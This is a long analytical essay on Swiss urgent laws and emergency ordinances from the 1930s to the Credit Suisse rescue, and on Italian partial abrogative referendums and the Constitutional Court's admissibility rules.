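Parliament uses a simple federal decree for individual decisions that neither the Constitution nor the law makes subject to referendum. These include adopting the budget and approving spending commitments, army deployments and the route of the national roads. By the Parlamentsdienste's count, parliament passed 1,946 acts of all kinds between 2007 and 2023, and voters could not challenge 900 of them (46%). Only 44 of those 900 laid down general rules.

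The Constitution (Swiss Confederation 2024) requires a federal act for the basic rules on taxes, political rights, people's rights and duties, and the tasks of the federal government. A federal act can also delegate law-making power, usually to the government, which then issues ordinances, as it did for the list of favoured countries in the arms-export case.

### The urgency clause in the 1930s

Under the 1874 Constitution, the optional referendum covered federal laws and generally binding decrees, except decrees "of an urgent nature". The Constitution did not define urgency. A simple majority in each chamber could declare a decree urgent, and it then took effect at once, with no referendum before or after.

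During the Depression, referendum challenges from all sides were blocking legislation, and parliament turned to this clause. From 1931 it kept about 90 decrees from voters, mostly on economic and social policy, according to Rielle's *Ein kleiner Schritt zurück zur direkten Demokratie* (2010). Linder and Mueller think this helped Switzerland overcome the crisis. It may have, but the need for speed explains only why a decree had to take effect immediately, not why voters could not reject it a year later.

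Some of these measures later became permanent. According to Swissvotes, when the government proposed new economic articles for the Constitution in 1937, parliament had already used urgent decrees to introduce several of the measures the articles would authorise. Voters accepted a version of the articles in 1947, after living with some of the policies for a decade.

Opponents of the practice launched five popular initiatives in the 1930s. Voters clearly rejected the first, from the Communist Party, in February 1938. It would have limited urgent measures to those in the interest of "working people". The government said this test came from the thinking of a foreign state. Shortly before that vote, a broader alliance of Social Democrats, trade unions, white-collar associations and small farmers submitted an initiative with over 300,000 signatures, collected in a few months. It defined urgent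 decrees as those whose entry into force could not wait, required a two-thirds majority in each chamber to pass them, and limited them to three years.

The government accepted the definition but replaced the two-thirds majority with a majority of all members, and the three-year maximum with a duty to set some time limit. The alliance withdrew its initiative in favour of this weaker text, and 69.1% of voters approved it in January 1939. Urgent decrees were still not subject to a referendum. Kley (2015), in *Die Umsetzung von Volksinitiativen aus politisch-historischer Sicht*, concludes that the change had no effect, because parliament could extend a decree as often as it liked. He adds that parliament had never meant the reform to solve the problem.

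### Full powers in two world wars

The urgency clause left decisions with parliament, but in both world wars parliament handed them to the government. On 3 August 1914 it almost unanimously gave the Federal Council unlimited power to protect the country's security, integrity, neutrality and economic supply. The Constitution did not mention such "full powers", so their only legal basis was parliament's decision, which rested on the argument that the country's survival came first. Parliament had made similar grants in the nineteenth century, but none on this scale.

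The Swiss government issued more than 1,000 emergency decrees during the First World War, according to 1914-1918-online's *Vollmachtenregime* (2015). Many changed existing laws or overrode the cantons, and others censored the press. Most people seem to have accepted the decrees at first, perhaps because they expected a short war. In early 1916 the governments of Vaud and Geneva demanded limits on what they called a dictatorial regime. The Federal Council kept its powers but agreed to report to parliament every few months.

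The government also refused to give up its emergency powers after the armistice, when a general strike had raised fears of revolution. Parliament gained a right to veto new emergency decrees in April 1919, and the regime ended in late 1921, three years after the war. Existing decrees stayed in force for as long as the government thought them necessary. Koelz (2004) writes that the executive had grown used to a convenient way of governing, and that the main difficulty with emergency law is abolishing it after the emergency. Schneider's *Die Schweiz im Ausnahmezustand* traces decades of Swiss emergency rule back to this period.

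On 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland, parliament again granted the Federal Council full powers. Between then and 1945 the Federal Council issued some 1,800 emergency ordinances, while parliament adopted about 220 laws and ordinances. Voters could not challenge the emergency ordinances, which restricted or suspended almost every constitutional right and could regulate matters that belonged to the cantons. Parliament kept some control through special committees, and the files of the National Council's committee run to 1952, according to Dodis' *Nationalrat/Vollmachtenkommission*.

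### The initiative for a return to direct democracy

In 1945 parliament reduced the full powers but left the government with emergency authority in many areas, and the urgency clause remained. In July 1946 the Ligue Vaudoise, a right-wing movement from the canton of Vaud, submitted two popular initiatives "for the return to direct democracy". One proposed a stricter urgency clause, with a referendum on urgent laws after they had taken effect. The other would have ended the full powers and every urgent decree then in force by 20 August 1947.

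The Ligue defended voters' rights even though its founder, Marcel Regamey, loathed democracy and in 1944 lamented the fall of the Third Reich, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy made a comeback after authoritarian rule* (2019). The Ligue opposed centralised government, and emergency rule had concentrated power in Bern.

The government put both initiatives aside. Kley describes this as a habit the authorities had developed since 1930. They left valid initiatives pending for years until the subject no longer mattered, and in 1976 parliament wrote off one that had waited 43 years. The government sent parliament its opinion on the stricter urgency clause only in February 1948, after members of parliament had intervened. By then, the date in the other initiative had passed, and the government considered whether this made that initiative void.

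Parliament opposed the stricter clause by 110 votes to 13 in the National Council and 19 to 1 in the Council of States. The Radicals, the Catholic-Conservatives, the farmers' party, the Social Democrats and the Communists all recommended a No vote, as did the farmers' association and the trade union federation. This suggests that the parties and organisations best placed to use the referendum had come to value laws that were exempt from it.

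The Radicals argued that nobody could write rules for emergencies in advance. The farmers' association feared that demagogues would paralyse the government and parliament, and the unions feared that opponents would use referendums to undo recent social reforms. The Catholic-Conservative Karl Wick warned in 1948 that a state could "democratise itself to death".

Kley finds the official objections weak and full of distrust of the people. The warning about paralysis was exaggerated, because parliament could still have put a law into force immediately, and voters could have ended it only after a year. The unions had a better argument. Some of the reforms they valued had been introduced under emergency law, and nobody knew whether voters would have accepted them.

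Supporters of the initiative accused the government of using its powers to favour particular industries. Many regional branches of the large parties broke with the national leadership and recommended a Yes (Rielle, 2010, *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen*). On 11 September 1949, the initiative passed with 50.7% of the vote and a majority of the cantons, on a turnout of 43%. It was only the seventh initiative to succeed since 1891.

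Parliament now feared that voters would accept the other initiative as well. It passed a decree under which the full powers and all remaining emergency ordinances would expire at the end of 1952, seven years after the war. The Ligue withdrew its initiative in early 1951.

Voters could not have ended the practice with the optional referendum, because the measures they objected to were exempt from it. They needed a popular initiative, and even then the government delayed the vote for three years.

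### Today's rules for urgent laws

Article 165 of the present Constitution keeps the main rules of 1949. Parliament can declare a law urgent if it cannot wait to come into force, and must limit how long the law lasts. A majority of all members of each chamber must agree (at least 101 of 200 in the National Council and 24 of 46 in the Council of States), so an absence has the same effect as a vote against urgency.

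If parliament passes an urgent law on 1 March, what happens next depends on how long the law lasts and whether the Constitution gives the federal government power over its subject.

If the law lasts a year or less, there is no referendum, even if it has no basis in the Constitution. It simply expires.

If the law lasts three years and has a constitutional basis, opponents have the usual 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. If they fail, the law runs for its three years. If they succeed, it lapses on 1 March of the following year unless voters have approved it by then, so a vote delayed past that date ends the law. In Italy, a law stays in force unless its opponents win the referendum.

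If an urgent law lasts three years but lacks a constitutional basis, for example because the subject belongs to the cantons, a vote is held automatically, with no need to collect signatures. The law lapses after a year unless majorities of both voters and cantons have approved it. Parliament may not renew an urgent law that has failed in a popular vote.

Swiss voters never get a say on an urgent law that lasts a year or less. Linder and Mueller write that since 1949 the urgency clause has only suspended direct democracy, for a year at most, but this is true only of longer laws. Article 165 does not expressly stop parliament from following one short law with another, because it bans renewal only after voters have rejected a law. Parliament seems to do this rarely. It passed 44 sets of rules without a referendum between 2007 and 2023, and that total includes its own ordinances as well as any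 short urgent laws.

Parliament decides for itself whether a law is urgent, and no court can overrule it. Under Article 190 of the Constitution, Swiss courts must apply federal acts, including urgent ones, even if they think them unconstitutional. Linder and Mueller report that parliament interprets urgency broadly, and they agree with an old criticism by the constitutional lawyer Auer that the rules leave parliament too much power.

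In the 2015–2019 legislature, parliament passed only one urgent law of the kind that voters can challenge after it takes effect. In the next legislature it passed 20, or 8% of all acts open to an optional referendum. The pandemic accounts for much of the rise, but parliament also used an urgent law in September 2022 to speed up the building of large solar plants in the Alps, because it feared power shortages in winter. Such plants take years to build, so waiting a few months for a referendum would probably have made little difference to the supply that winter.

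### Three votes on the Covid-19 Act

The government began its response to the pandemic in 2020 by issuing ordinances under the Epidemics Act, an ordinary law that voters had accepted in 2013. It then also relied on Article 185 of the Constitution, which allows ordinances against serious threats to public order or security. An ordinance under Article 185 expires after six months unless the government has sent parliament a draft to replace it by then. Parliament introduced this limit in 2011, after the government had used an emergency ordinance to help rescue the bank UBS in 2008.

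Parliament passed the Covid-19 Act in September 2020 and declared it urgent. The Act set out which further measures the government could take and how it should support people and businesses, according to the Swiss government (2021). Parliament then amended the Act several times. Opponents collected enough signatures to force referendums on the original Act and two of the amendments.

| Passed by parliament | Popular vote | Yes (%) | When a No would have ended it |
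|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | June 2021 | 60.2 | September 2021 |
| March 2021 | November 2021 | 62.0 | March 2022 |
| December 2022 | June 2023 | 61.9 | December 2023 |

Each vote came six to nine months after parliament had acted, and if the opponents had won, the measures would still have stayed in force for another three to six months. A No in the first vote would have undone little, because most of the original Act was due to expire at the end of 2021 anyway and the authorities had already paid out much of the aid. It would not have affected the closures of shops and restaurants, which were based on the Epidemics Act.

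The November 2021 vote had more practical importance, because the amendment included the legal basis for the Covid certificate, which people then had to show in restaurants. It also had the hardest campaign. Opponents attacked journalists at demonstrations, and many people thought the police response was excessive, according to Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law*. Turnout was 65.7%, the fourth highest in Swiss history.

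By June 2023, the measures in dispute were mostly precautions. They let the government issue certificates if other countries required them for travel, reactivate a tracing app, and import medicines not yet authorised in Switzerland. The Yes vote kept these powers until mid-2024, about six months longer than a No vote, which would have ended them in mid-December 2023. The Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* (2023) gives turnout as 42.5%.

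Jean-Luc Addor, a People's Party member of parliament who opposed the extension, took some comfort from the 40% who voted No, according to Swissinfo. The votes at least gave opponents an official way to contest the policy and show how much support they had. No comparable national vote was possible on the ordinances of spring 2020, which had closed much of the country.

### The Credit Suisse ordinances

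Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was close to collapse in March 2023 as customers withdrew their money. The Federal Council issued an emergency ordinance on 16 March and extended it on 19 March, when it announced that UBS would take over the bank. The ordinance let the two banks merge without a shareholder vote. It also let the federal government guarantee up to 100 billion francs in central bank loans, and the government promised to cover up to nine billion francs of UBS's losses. Also on 19 March, the financial regulator, FINMA, wrote off Credit Suisse bonds with a face value of about 16 billion francs.

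Parliament's six-member finance delegation approved the 109 billion francs of commitments on behalf of both chambers. When the full parliament met in April, the National Council refused its approval, but this had no legal effect because the government had already signed the commitments. Voters had no say because they cannot challenge an emergency ordinance, and even a normal parliamentary vote on the money would have taken the form of a simple federal decree, which is not subject to referendum.

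The rule that the government must send parliament a replacement within six months also gave voters little power to block the measure in this case. The government presented a draft law in September 2023, which would have been open to a referendum. But UBS had given up both guarantees in August, so it was too late for parliament or voters to prevent the risk to public money.

Courts have more power over emergency ordinances than over urgent laws, because their duty to apply federal acts does not extend to rules the government makes by itself. A person affected by a decision can ask a court to check whether the ordinance behind it is lawful. Holders of the written-off bonds did so, and in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour. It found that FINMA lacked a sufficient legal basis for the write-off and that the clause the government added to its ordinance on 19 March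 did not provide one. The ruling did not undo the takeover. FINMA and UBS appealed.

Parliament has made it easier for itself to react to emergency ordinances. Under the Parliament Act, as reproduced by the legal website Lawbrary, an extraordinary session must take place immediately once the government issues or changes such an ordinance. The government or a quarter of either chamber's members can request such a session. This gives parliament an earlier say, but the Credit Suisse commitments were in place within a weekend, before any session could have met.

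### Speed and late votes

The case for acting before a vote is very strong when a bank may fail within days. It is also strong in a pandemic, which could end before an ordinary law got through a referendum.

When voters decide on an urgent law after it has taken effect, however, they already know the new rules and may depend on them, and a No vote cannot recover money already spent. If the Venice Commission is right that voters are slower to oppose a law already in force, urgent laws should survive referendums more often than ordinary laws.

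The official figures fit this. Between 2007 and 2023, opponents forced votes on 48 acts that had not yet taken effect, and voters rejected 18. Opponents also forced votes on four urgent laws already in force, and voters accepted all four. But four votes are very few, and three of them were on the Covid-19 Act. The other, in 2013, was on tighter asylum rules. If each urgent law had faced the same risk of defeat as an ordinary law, there would still have been about a 15% chance of all four passing.

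The Covid-19 results may also simply mean that most people agreed with the policy. If voters had said Yes mainly because they feared disruption, support should have fallen by 2023, when a No would have disrupted very little, but it stayed at about 62%.

The threat of a late vote probably also does less to change a bill beforehand. With an ordinary law, an association can offer to drop its threat of a referendum, and so let the law start sooner, if the government makes concessions. An urgent law starts at once whatever the association does, and it stays in force for most of a year even if voters are certain to reject it. The threat gives the association almost no leverage over a subsidy or rescue that will be complete by then. It matters more for rules that the government wants to keep for several years.

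Parliament has used urgency much less often since the worst abuses in the 1930s. It passed 13 urgent laws open to a later optional referendum in the twelve years before the parliamentary term of the pandemic, compared with about 90 urgent decrees in roughly eight years of the 1930s. The 1949 reform may partly explain the drop, though Switzerland also had no comparable depression in those twelve years.

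The time limit may protect voters as much as the late vote does. To keep an urgent measure, parliament must pass an extension, and opponents can collect signatures again if the extension lasts more than a year. This is how the Covid-19 Act came to a third vote in 2023. The full powers of 1939 had no expiry date, so opponents had to force the government to give up those powers.

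## How repealing part of a law can create a new one

Swiss voters have to accept or reject a law as a whole. Article 75 of the Italian Constitution also allows partial abrogation, which is the repeal of selected articles, clauses or even single words. The rest of the law stays in force, and it can mean something parliament never intended.

### Rules, exceptions and single words

A partial repeal has the most predictable effect when it removes a self-contained rule. In April 1993, for example, Italians voted to end state funding of political parties. The parties lost the money, but the rules on other subjects kept their meaning.

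A repeal can also widen a general rule by removing an exception to it. Under Italian law, a company that hires a contractor shares liability for some injuries to the contractor's workers. One sentence exempts the company from liability for risks specific to the contractor's trade, so a firm that hires roofers might not be liable if one falls off the roof. A 2025 referendum question, reproduced in Comune di Castelfranco Veneto's *Quesiti referendum 2025 da GU* (2025), would have struck out that sentence. Parliament had written the general rule but had chosen not to apply it to those risks.

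In other cases, campaigners cut words out of a sentence so that the remaining words state a rule parliament never passed. For example, if a law says that no shop may open on Sundays without a permit, striking out "without a permit" turns a licensing system into a complete ban. Italian lawyers call such questions "manipulative".

Removing an exception is often hard to distinguish from manipulating the law, because both produce a rule that parliament decided against. They differ in how much of the new rule parliament had already written for a similar purpose. The 2025 citizenship question was a borderline case.

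### The citizenship question of 2025

Article 9 of the 1992 citizenship law lists the foreigners who may apply for Italian citizenship and how long they must have lived in Italy. Most people from outside the European Union need ten years. +Europa, a small pro-European party, wanted to halve the requirement to bring Italy into line with other European countries, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*. A referendum cannot replace "ten" with "five", so the promoters found a "five" already in the law, in a clause about adults adopted by Italians.

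| Clause | Text in force (translated) | Words to delete | Text that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter b | to the adult foreigner adopted by an Italian citizen who has legally resided in the territory of the Republic for at least five years after the adoption | "adopted by an Italian citizen" and "after the adoption" | to the adult foreigner who has legally resided in the territory of the Republic for at least five years |
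| Letter f | to the foreigner who has legally resided for at least ten years in the territory of the Republic | the whole clause | nothing |

The plan needed both deletions. If voters had repealed only letter f, most adults from outside the EU would have had no way to apply. If they had cut only the words in letter b, the law would have contained a five-year rule and a ten-year rule for the same people. The plan would also have helped adopted adults slightly, because their five years would no longer have started with the adoption.

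The Constitutional Court's *Sentenza 11/2025* (2025), which let the question go to voters, treated the result as the extension of a rule already in the law. Stateless people and refugees already qualify for citizenship after five years, and a 1912 law had set the same period for foreigners in general. But parliament chose ten years for ordinary applicants in 1992, so a five-year rule for everyone would have been the promoters' choice.

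In June 2025 about 65% of those who took part voted Yes, according to Hix, but turnout was only about 30%, so the ten-year rule stayed.

### One preference instead of four

Partial abrogation had its greatest effect on Italy's electoral system. In 1990 reformers led by Mario Segni, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, allied with the Radicals, a small libertarian party that had campaigned through referendums since the 1970s. They blamed proportional representation for weak government and wanted something closer to the British system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins the seat. They requested three referendums, on the electoral laws for the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies and the larger towns. The Constitutional Court allowed only the most modest of these, the one on the Chamber.

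Voters for the Chamber chose a party list and could then name several preferred candidates on it. The law allowed a voter to express "the preference" only for candidates on the chosen list. A separate sentence set the number of preferences at three in districts with up to 15 deputies and four in larger ones. The promoters proposed deleting that sentence, along with related phrases elsewhere.

After the deletion, the limit of one preference would depend on the singular noun in "the preference". Opponents pointed out that a text without a number might allow any number of preferences. The Corte costituzionale replied in *Sentenza 47/1991* (1991) that the singular means one in everyday language.

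The promoters said they wanted to make electoral fraud harder. When voters could choose three or four names, a local politician could give each voter a different combination and check at the count whether it appeared. A single preference makes this much harder. The question also removed the option of identifying a candidate by number instead of name.

Some party leaders had urged people to stay at home on 9 June 1991, but turnout reached 62.5% and 95.6% voted Yes, according to the Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali's *Referendum popolari*. The change was small, but it showed the reformers that they could alter an electoral law by deleting parts of it.

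### The Senate law of 1948

The Senate law already contained the single-seat districts that the reformers wanted, 238 in all, but a candidate needed at least 65% of the vote to win a seat directly. Hardly any candidate reached that threshold, so officials added up each party's votes across the region and shared out the seats in proportion. Without the threshold, the leading candidate in each district would win.

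Under the 1948 text, the winner was the candidate with "a number of valid votes not lower than 65 per cent of those voting". Deleting the percentage would have left the grammatically incomplete phrase "a number of valid votes not lower".

Gratteri's *«Una modifica di carattere lessicale»* describes how the promoters got parliament to fix the sentence. In early 1991 the Senate was discussing a minor bill by Nicola Mancino to stop blank ballots from affecting how candidates ranked. Peppino Calderisi, a Radical and one of the promoters, suggested slipping a small change of wording into the bill. Senator Lorenzo Strik Lievers thought the idea almost mad but proposed the amendment on 27 February, describing it as purely technical. The Senate accepted it while paying little attention.

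| Version of the law | Text in force (translated) | Text left by deleting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | the candidate who has obtained a number of valid votes not lower than 65 per cent of those voting | the candidate who has obtained a number of valid votes not lower |
| 1992 | the candidate who has obtained the greatest number of the valid votes cast in the district, in any case not lower than 65 per cent of their total | the candidate who has obtained the greatest number of the valid votes cast in the district |

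The new sentence kept the same threshold except for how it treated blank ballots, but a single deletion could now turn it into a British-style rule. Newspapers revealed the trick in August 1991, before the law had taken effect. President Francesco Cossiga sent the bill back to parliament, officially because he thought such changes belonged in a wider reform. In January 1992 both chambers passed it again, by 383 votes to 3 in the Chamber and 177 to none in the Senate. The promoters had drafted their question against the old text, so the Court of Cassation's referendum office transferred it to the new one.

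Much of this account comes from Calderisi's own notes, and he had reason to exaggerate his role. But the parliamentary record and newspapers of the time support its description of the main events.

The promoters also had to make the rest of the law work. The Senate had 315 seats but only 238 districts, and the other 77 seats would still be shared out proportionally. The existing law excluded from that calculation every vote cast in a district that had already elected its senator, so once every district elected one directly, no votes would be left to count. The promoters therefore struck out a phrase meaning "who stood in the districts", so that the law excluded only the votes for winning candidates.

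Another set of cuts changed the purpose of a clause about regions where only one district had failed to elect a senator directly. With a few words removed, it became a tie-breaking rule under which the older candidate wins. The Corte costituzionale accepted all of this in *Sentenza 32/1993* (1993), but acknowledged that the resulting system would have flaws, such as a mix of the two methods that varied from region to region.

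On 18 and 19 April 1993, 82.7% voted Yes on a turnout of 77.1% (Consiglio regionale del Piemonte, *I referendum dal 1946 a oggi*). By then Segni had left the Christian Democrats to campaign for the referendum (The Christian Science Monitor, *The Italian Example*).

### From the Senate to the Chamber

The result gave the Senate a new voting system but left the Chamber's unchanged. The Christian Science Monitor's *Italians Reject the System That Empowered Parties* reported that the Chamber would not necessarily follow. Inwinkl (1993) reported in the newspaper *L'Unità* that the former Communists, the Socialists and two smaller parties wanted two rounds of voting, and that the idea was gaining ground among Christian Democrats.

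On 4 August 1993 parliament passed new electoral laws for both chambers. Each law filled about three quarters of the seats by a single round of voting in one-member districts and the rest proportionally. *La nuova legge elettorale in parlamento*, a study of how parliament made the laws, notes that members took less interest in the Senate reform because the referendum had largely settled it.

The Chamber nevertheless got a system much like the one the deletions had produced for the Senate. The Senate's proportional quarter had come from the gap between 315 seats and 238 districts in the 1948 law, and the referendum's promoters could not choose another share. Parliament could have chosen any share for the Chamber, but it chose almost the same one. The referendum had probably made the Senate's formula the easiest for divided parties to agree on.

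### Why deletion can amount to lawmaking

A vote on a whole law has two possible outcomes, the law or no law. If the promoters of a referendum can strike out any words in a 20-word sentence, there are 2^20 possible results, or just over a million. Nearly all are nonsense, and the Constitutional Court would reject many of the others, but the promoters need only one version that makes sense and does what they want.

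Promoters who can choose that version can, in effect, propose law. In the worked example based on Moser's model, parliament could move the law well past what the middle voter wanted because it wrote the bill. In a partial repeal, the promoters write the question, so they gain this advantage if they can find a suitable deletion and enough people turn out. Parliament can still legislate afterwards.

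The government's lawyers made a similar objection to the electoral questions of 1990. They argued that the promoters were replacing parliament's rule with one of several possible alternatives, rather than simply removing it, and that the Constitution gives voters no such power. The Court has long accepted that a repeal makes law. In its words, to repeal is not to refrain from regulating but to regulate differently. It tries to stop only questions that build an entirely new rule out of fragments of the old law.

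Every repeal changes the law, even the repeal of a whole statute, but the promoters of the 1974 vote on divorce could not design what would follow. A Yes would have returned Italy to having no divorce. In 1993 the promoters drafted legislation, although they added no words to the statute. They selected the voting method, decided which votes counted towards the remaining seats, and supplied a tie-break.

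### What deletion cannot do

Promoters can create a new rule only from words already in the law. Article 9 of the citizenship law mentions residence periods of three, four, five and ten years, so no deletion could have produced a seven-year rule. The simplest cut, removing "for at least ten years" from letter f, would have let foreigners apply as soon as they were legally resident.

A No vote in such a referendum doesn't show that someone is content with the existing law. A voter who thinks eight years of residence would be right is closer to the current ten than to the proposed five, so she votes No although she wants a shorter period. In June 2025 the Yes share on citizenship was more than 20 points lower than on the four labour questions voted on the same day. Hix attributes the gap to people's differing views on economic and cultural issues, which seems likely to be the main reason, but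 some No voters may have wanted a smaller change.

The electoral referendums were also limited to what deletion could produce. The promoters of the 1991 referendum could have extended the limit of three or four preferences to the whole country, but they could not have set it at two. In 1993 many reformers who voted Yes would have preferred a two-round system like France's, but the Senate law contained nothing about a second round, so no deletion could create one.

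A law's wording therefore affects how others can later change it. Gratteri cites the constitutional lawyer Roberto Bin, who believed that some of the people behind the Chamber's 1993 electoral law had worded it so that a later referendum could reshape it. Legislators could also protect a rule by spreading it over several clauses that stop making sense if anyone cuts them.

### Unreadable questions and a reluctant parliament

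Critics object first that voters can't understand the questions. The 1993 question listed fragments from three articles, including the single words "only" and "aforementioned". The deletions listed in a 2009 question on the Senate, as reproduced by Comune di Ragusa, included the words "of coalition" in one paragraph. A voter can learn almost nothing from such a list unless she has the full law beside her and knows how its parts fit together.

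Blando, in *Fra astensionismo e voce al popolo*, doubts that many people knew exactly what they would be voting on in 2025. He thinks only employers, lawyers, labour consultants and a few others understood the provisions on dismissal. He also worries that the formal question can differ from the political one people believe they are answering. The 1987 votes on nuclear power, for example, ended up putting the survival of Italy's nuclear plants in doubt, although the ballot questions were much narrower.

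The Court of Cassation's referendum office gives each question a short title. According to the 2025 title, the question would cut the residence period for non-EU adults from ten years to five. Voters could use the title to decide without working through the deletions, much as Swiss voters use the summary in their official booklet. But the title described a new rule rather than a repeal, which supports the critics' view that such questions are really proposals.

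A clear title also doesn't resolve the objection that the drafters choose the outcome. Segni, the constitutional lawyer Augusto Barbera and 17 other citizens submitted the Senate question. Signatories and voters could only accept or reject it, even if they wanted two rounds or a larger proportional share, whereas members of parliament can propose changes to a bill before the final vote. In 1993 even the wording that signatories had been asked to support changed after the promoters had submitted it. The legal scholar Amadei, whom Gratteri cites, complained that a question less clear than the one the Court had refused in 1991 acquired a precise meaning only through changes made by parliament and the Court of Cassation.

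Defenders answer that parliament would not have reformed itself. Its members owed their seats to the existing system, and a committee of both chambers already could not agree on a replacement. The senator who presented the Mancino law in December 1991 regretted that parties had left citizens no way to ask for change except the referendum. Gratteri concludes that the reform would probably not have happened without pressure from outside parliament.

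This defence is convincing for electoral laws, because members of parliament have a personal interest in them. It is weaker for citizenship, because a shorter residence period would not directly threaten anyone's seat. The parties have little to gain from helping foreigners who can't yet vote, but parliament may also have kept the ten-year rule because most of its members, and perhaps most voters, agreed with it.

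The Mancino law's history also suggests that parliament was less stubborn than the defence implies. Many members probably didn't understand the amendment when they first voted for it. By January 1992 the newspapers had explained it, and parliament could have blocked the promoters' plan by leaving the 1948 sentence unchanged, but it passed the amendment almost unanimously. Gratteri reads this as a silent surrender by parties that could not agree on a reform but were prepared to let voters impose one.

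## How the Constitutional Court decides which questions reach voters

The reformers who rewrote the Senate's electoral law in 1993 first needed the Constitutional Court to admit their question, and it had refused an earlier version two years before. Nobody can appeal the Court's admissibility decision, so a refusal ends the campaign no matter how many people have signed.

### Two checks after the signatures are in

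The Central Office for the Referendum, the panel at the Court of Cassation that checks the signatures, also confirms that the request concerns a law, or a measure with the force of law, that is still in effect. If the law has changed since the promoters filed, the office can adjust the question or stop the procedure before it reaches the Constitutional Court.

The 2024–25 round shows the timetable. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza n. 10* (2025), on 12 December 2024 the Central Office approved a request to repeal a law on regional autonomy. The Court heard arguments and ruled on 20 January 2025, and it published its reasons on 7 February. The President called the votes on the questions the Court had allowed on 31 March, and Italians voted in June.

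Only the promoters and the government have a right to submit arguments, but the Court may also accept papers from other interested groups and let them speak briefly. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza n. 50* (2022) lists about twenty organisations, from Catholic lawyers to the trade union confederation CGIL, that submitted papers on a question about killing with consent. In 2025 several hunting associations asked the Court to examine the online platform for signatures, which they thought had made referendums too easy to request. The Court replied that signatures were the Central Office's responsibility. The office had in any case found enough signatures without the online ones.

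Both checks come after the promoters have collected half a million signatures. The Court wrote in 1978 that an earlier check would be better, because people would know exactly what they were signing for, but the order has not changed.

### The exclusions written in Article 75

Article 75 itself excludes taxes, budgets, amnesties, pardons and treaties, and the Court has had to decide how far most of these categories extend.

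The Constitutional Court defines a tax law as one containing rules that create a tax, determine who owes it or provide for its collection. Rules about how to use the revenue don't count. The autonomy law of 2024 let regions keep a share of national taxes to pay for their new functions, but the Court held that this financing arrangement did not make it a tax law. A budget law must be closely tied to the yearly budget procedure. Many laws cost money without meeting this test, which is why Italians could vote on the state funding of parties.

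The wording of the treaty exclusion covers only laws authorising ratification, but the Court also bars referendums on laws that put a treaty into effect, because repealing one could leave Italy in breach of its obligations to other countries.

### The unwritten limits of 1978

In June 1977 a group that included Calderisi, who later helped plan the Senate referendum, filed eight requests at once. The government's lawyers asked the Court to refuse seven of them. The promoters answered that Article 75's list of exclusions was complete and covered none of their questions. The Court had ruled on such requests only twice before, according to *Il giudizio per l'ammissibilità del referendum* (2013), a digest by the Court's research service.

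In *Sentenza 16/1978*, the Corte costituzionale held that other limits follow from the Constitution as a whole and from the purpose of a referendum. It refused four of the eight requests and set out four grounds for refusal, which later judgments have built on.

| Ground for refusal | What it means | Example from 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | One question may not combine matters that have no common principle | 97 articles of the criminal code, on subjects from life imprisonment to blasphemy |
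| Constitutional rank | Voters may not repeal the Constitution, or laws that parliament could not repeal by an ordinary law | The 1929 agreements with the Holy See, which the Constitution protects |
| Content fixed by the Constitution | Voters may not repeal an ordinary law if its core repeats what the Constitution requires | The law establishing military courts in peacetime |
| Article 75's list | Voters may not repeal the listed laws, or others so closely tied to them that the exclusion is implied | The law putting the 1929 treaty with the Holy See into effect |

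The Court required each question to cover a single subject because a voter must be able to answer honestly. Suppose a voter wants to abolish life imprisonment but keep the law against obscene publications, and a single question would repeal both. She can vote Yes and lose a law she values, or abstain and have no influence. If she votes No and No wins, nobody can put the same question again for five years. The promoters argued that voters could decide for themselves if a question was too confused and reject it. The Court replied that "the sovereignty of the people does not entail the sovereignty of the promoters".

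A question can cover several topics and still pass. The same judgment admitted a request to repeal a 1975 law on public order, although the law dealt with bail, police use of weapons, the expulsion of foreigners and court notices sent by telephone. Parliament had passed these measures together to deal with political violence, and the Court accepted this as their common purpose. But the promoters could also have claimed a common purpose for many of their 97 articles, by describing them as the authoritarian parts of a code from 1930. The test therefore depends on how general a purpose the judges will accept, and it favours parliament's packages over those assembled by promoters.

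The Court also rejected the government's broader argument that voters could not repeal a law that puts a provision of the Constitution into effect. One request concerned the parliamentary commission that investigated accusations against ministers. The Constitution's rules required such a commission in some form, but the Court admitted the request because parliament could have organised the commission in many ways and could pass a new law after a repeal.

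Later judgments moved closer to the government's position. The Court now also excludes "constitutionally necessary" laws, and the 2025 autonomy judgment cites examples going back to 1997. A law is constitutionally necessary if the Constitution requires some law on the subject but leaves parliament free to choose much of the content. The 1978 exclusion was narrower, covering only laws whose core the Constitution had already fixed.

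### Electoral laws and the limit on cutting

Electoral laws are the clearest case for the broader exclusion. The Constitution lets parliament choose among many voting systems, but if voters repealed the existing one and parliament failed to agree on another, Italy could not hold an election. The Court did not face this problem in its 1978 judgment because none of the eight requests concerned the electoral law of a constitutional body, as the legal scholar Palumbo notes.

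In 1987, the Court refused a referendum question on elections to the council that governs judges' careers. It presented its reasoning as continuing the 1978 judgment, according to the Corte costituzionale's *Raccolta referendum in materia elettorale*. Under the rule it developed, a repeal must leave a complete electoral system that officials can use at once, even if parliament does nothing.

Promoters therefore cannot ask voters to abolish an entire electoral law. They have to propose deleting parts of it so that the remaining text still works as an electoral law, as the reformers did in 1991 and 1993. This rule is partly responsible for the complicated questions that critics dislike, since it prevents promoters from asking simpler ones.

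In 2012 promoters tried instead to restore the electoral rules of 1993, which a 2005 law had replaced. One request was to repeal the whole 2005 law. The other, reproduced in the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 13/2012* (2012), mostly struck out introductory phrases such as "Article 1 is replaced by the following". As Raffiotta explains, both relied on the old rules coming back into force once voters removed the law that had replaced them.

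The Court held that repealing a law does not automatically revive the rules it had replaced. On that view, a Yes vote would have left Italy without a usable electoral law, so the Court refused both requests. Morrone (2012), in *La sent. n. 13 del 2012*, argued that the refusal was not inevitable. Giupponi, in *La sent. n. 13/20120 della Corte costituzionale*, objected that the Court gave few reasons for treating the second question like the first. This criticism seems fair, because the second question targeted the very words that had removed the old rules. Italy also risked having no electoral law only if the Court was right about revival, which lawyers disputed.

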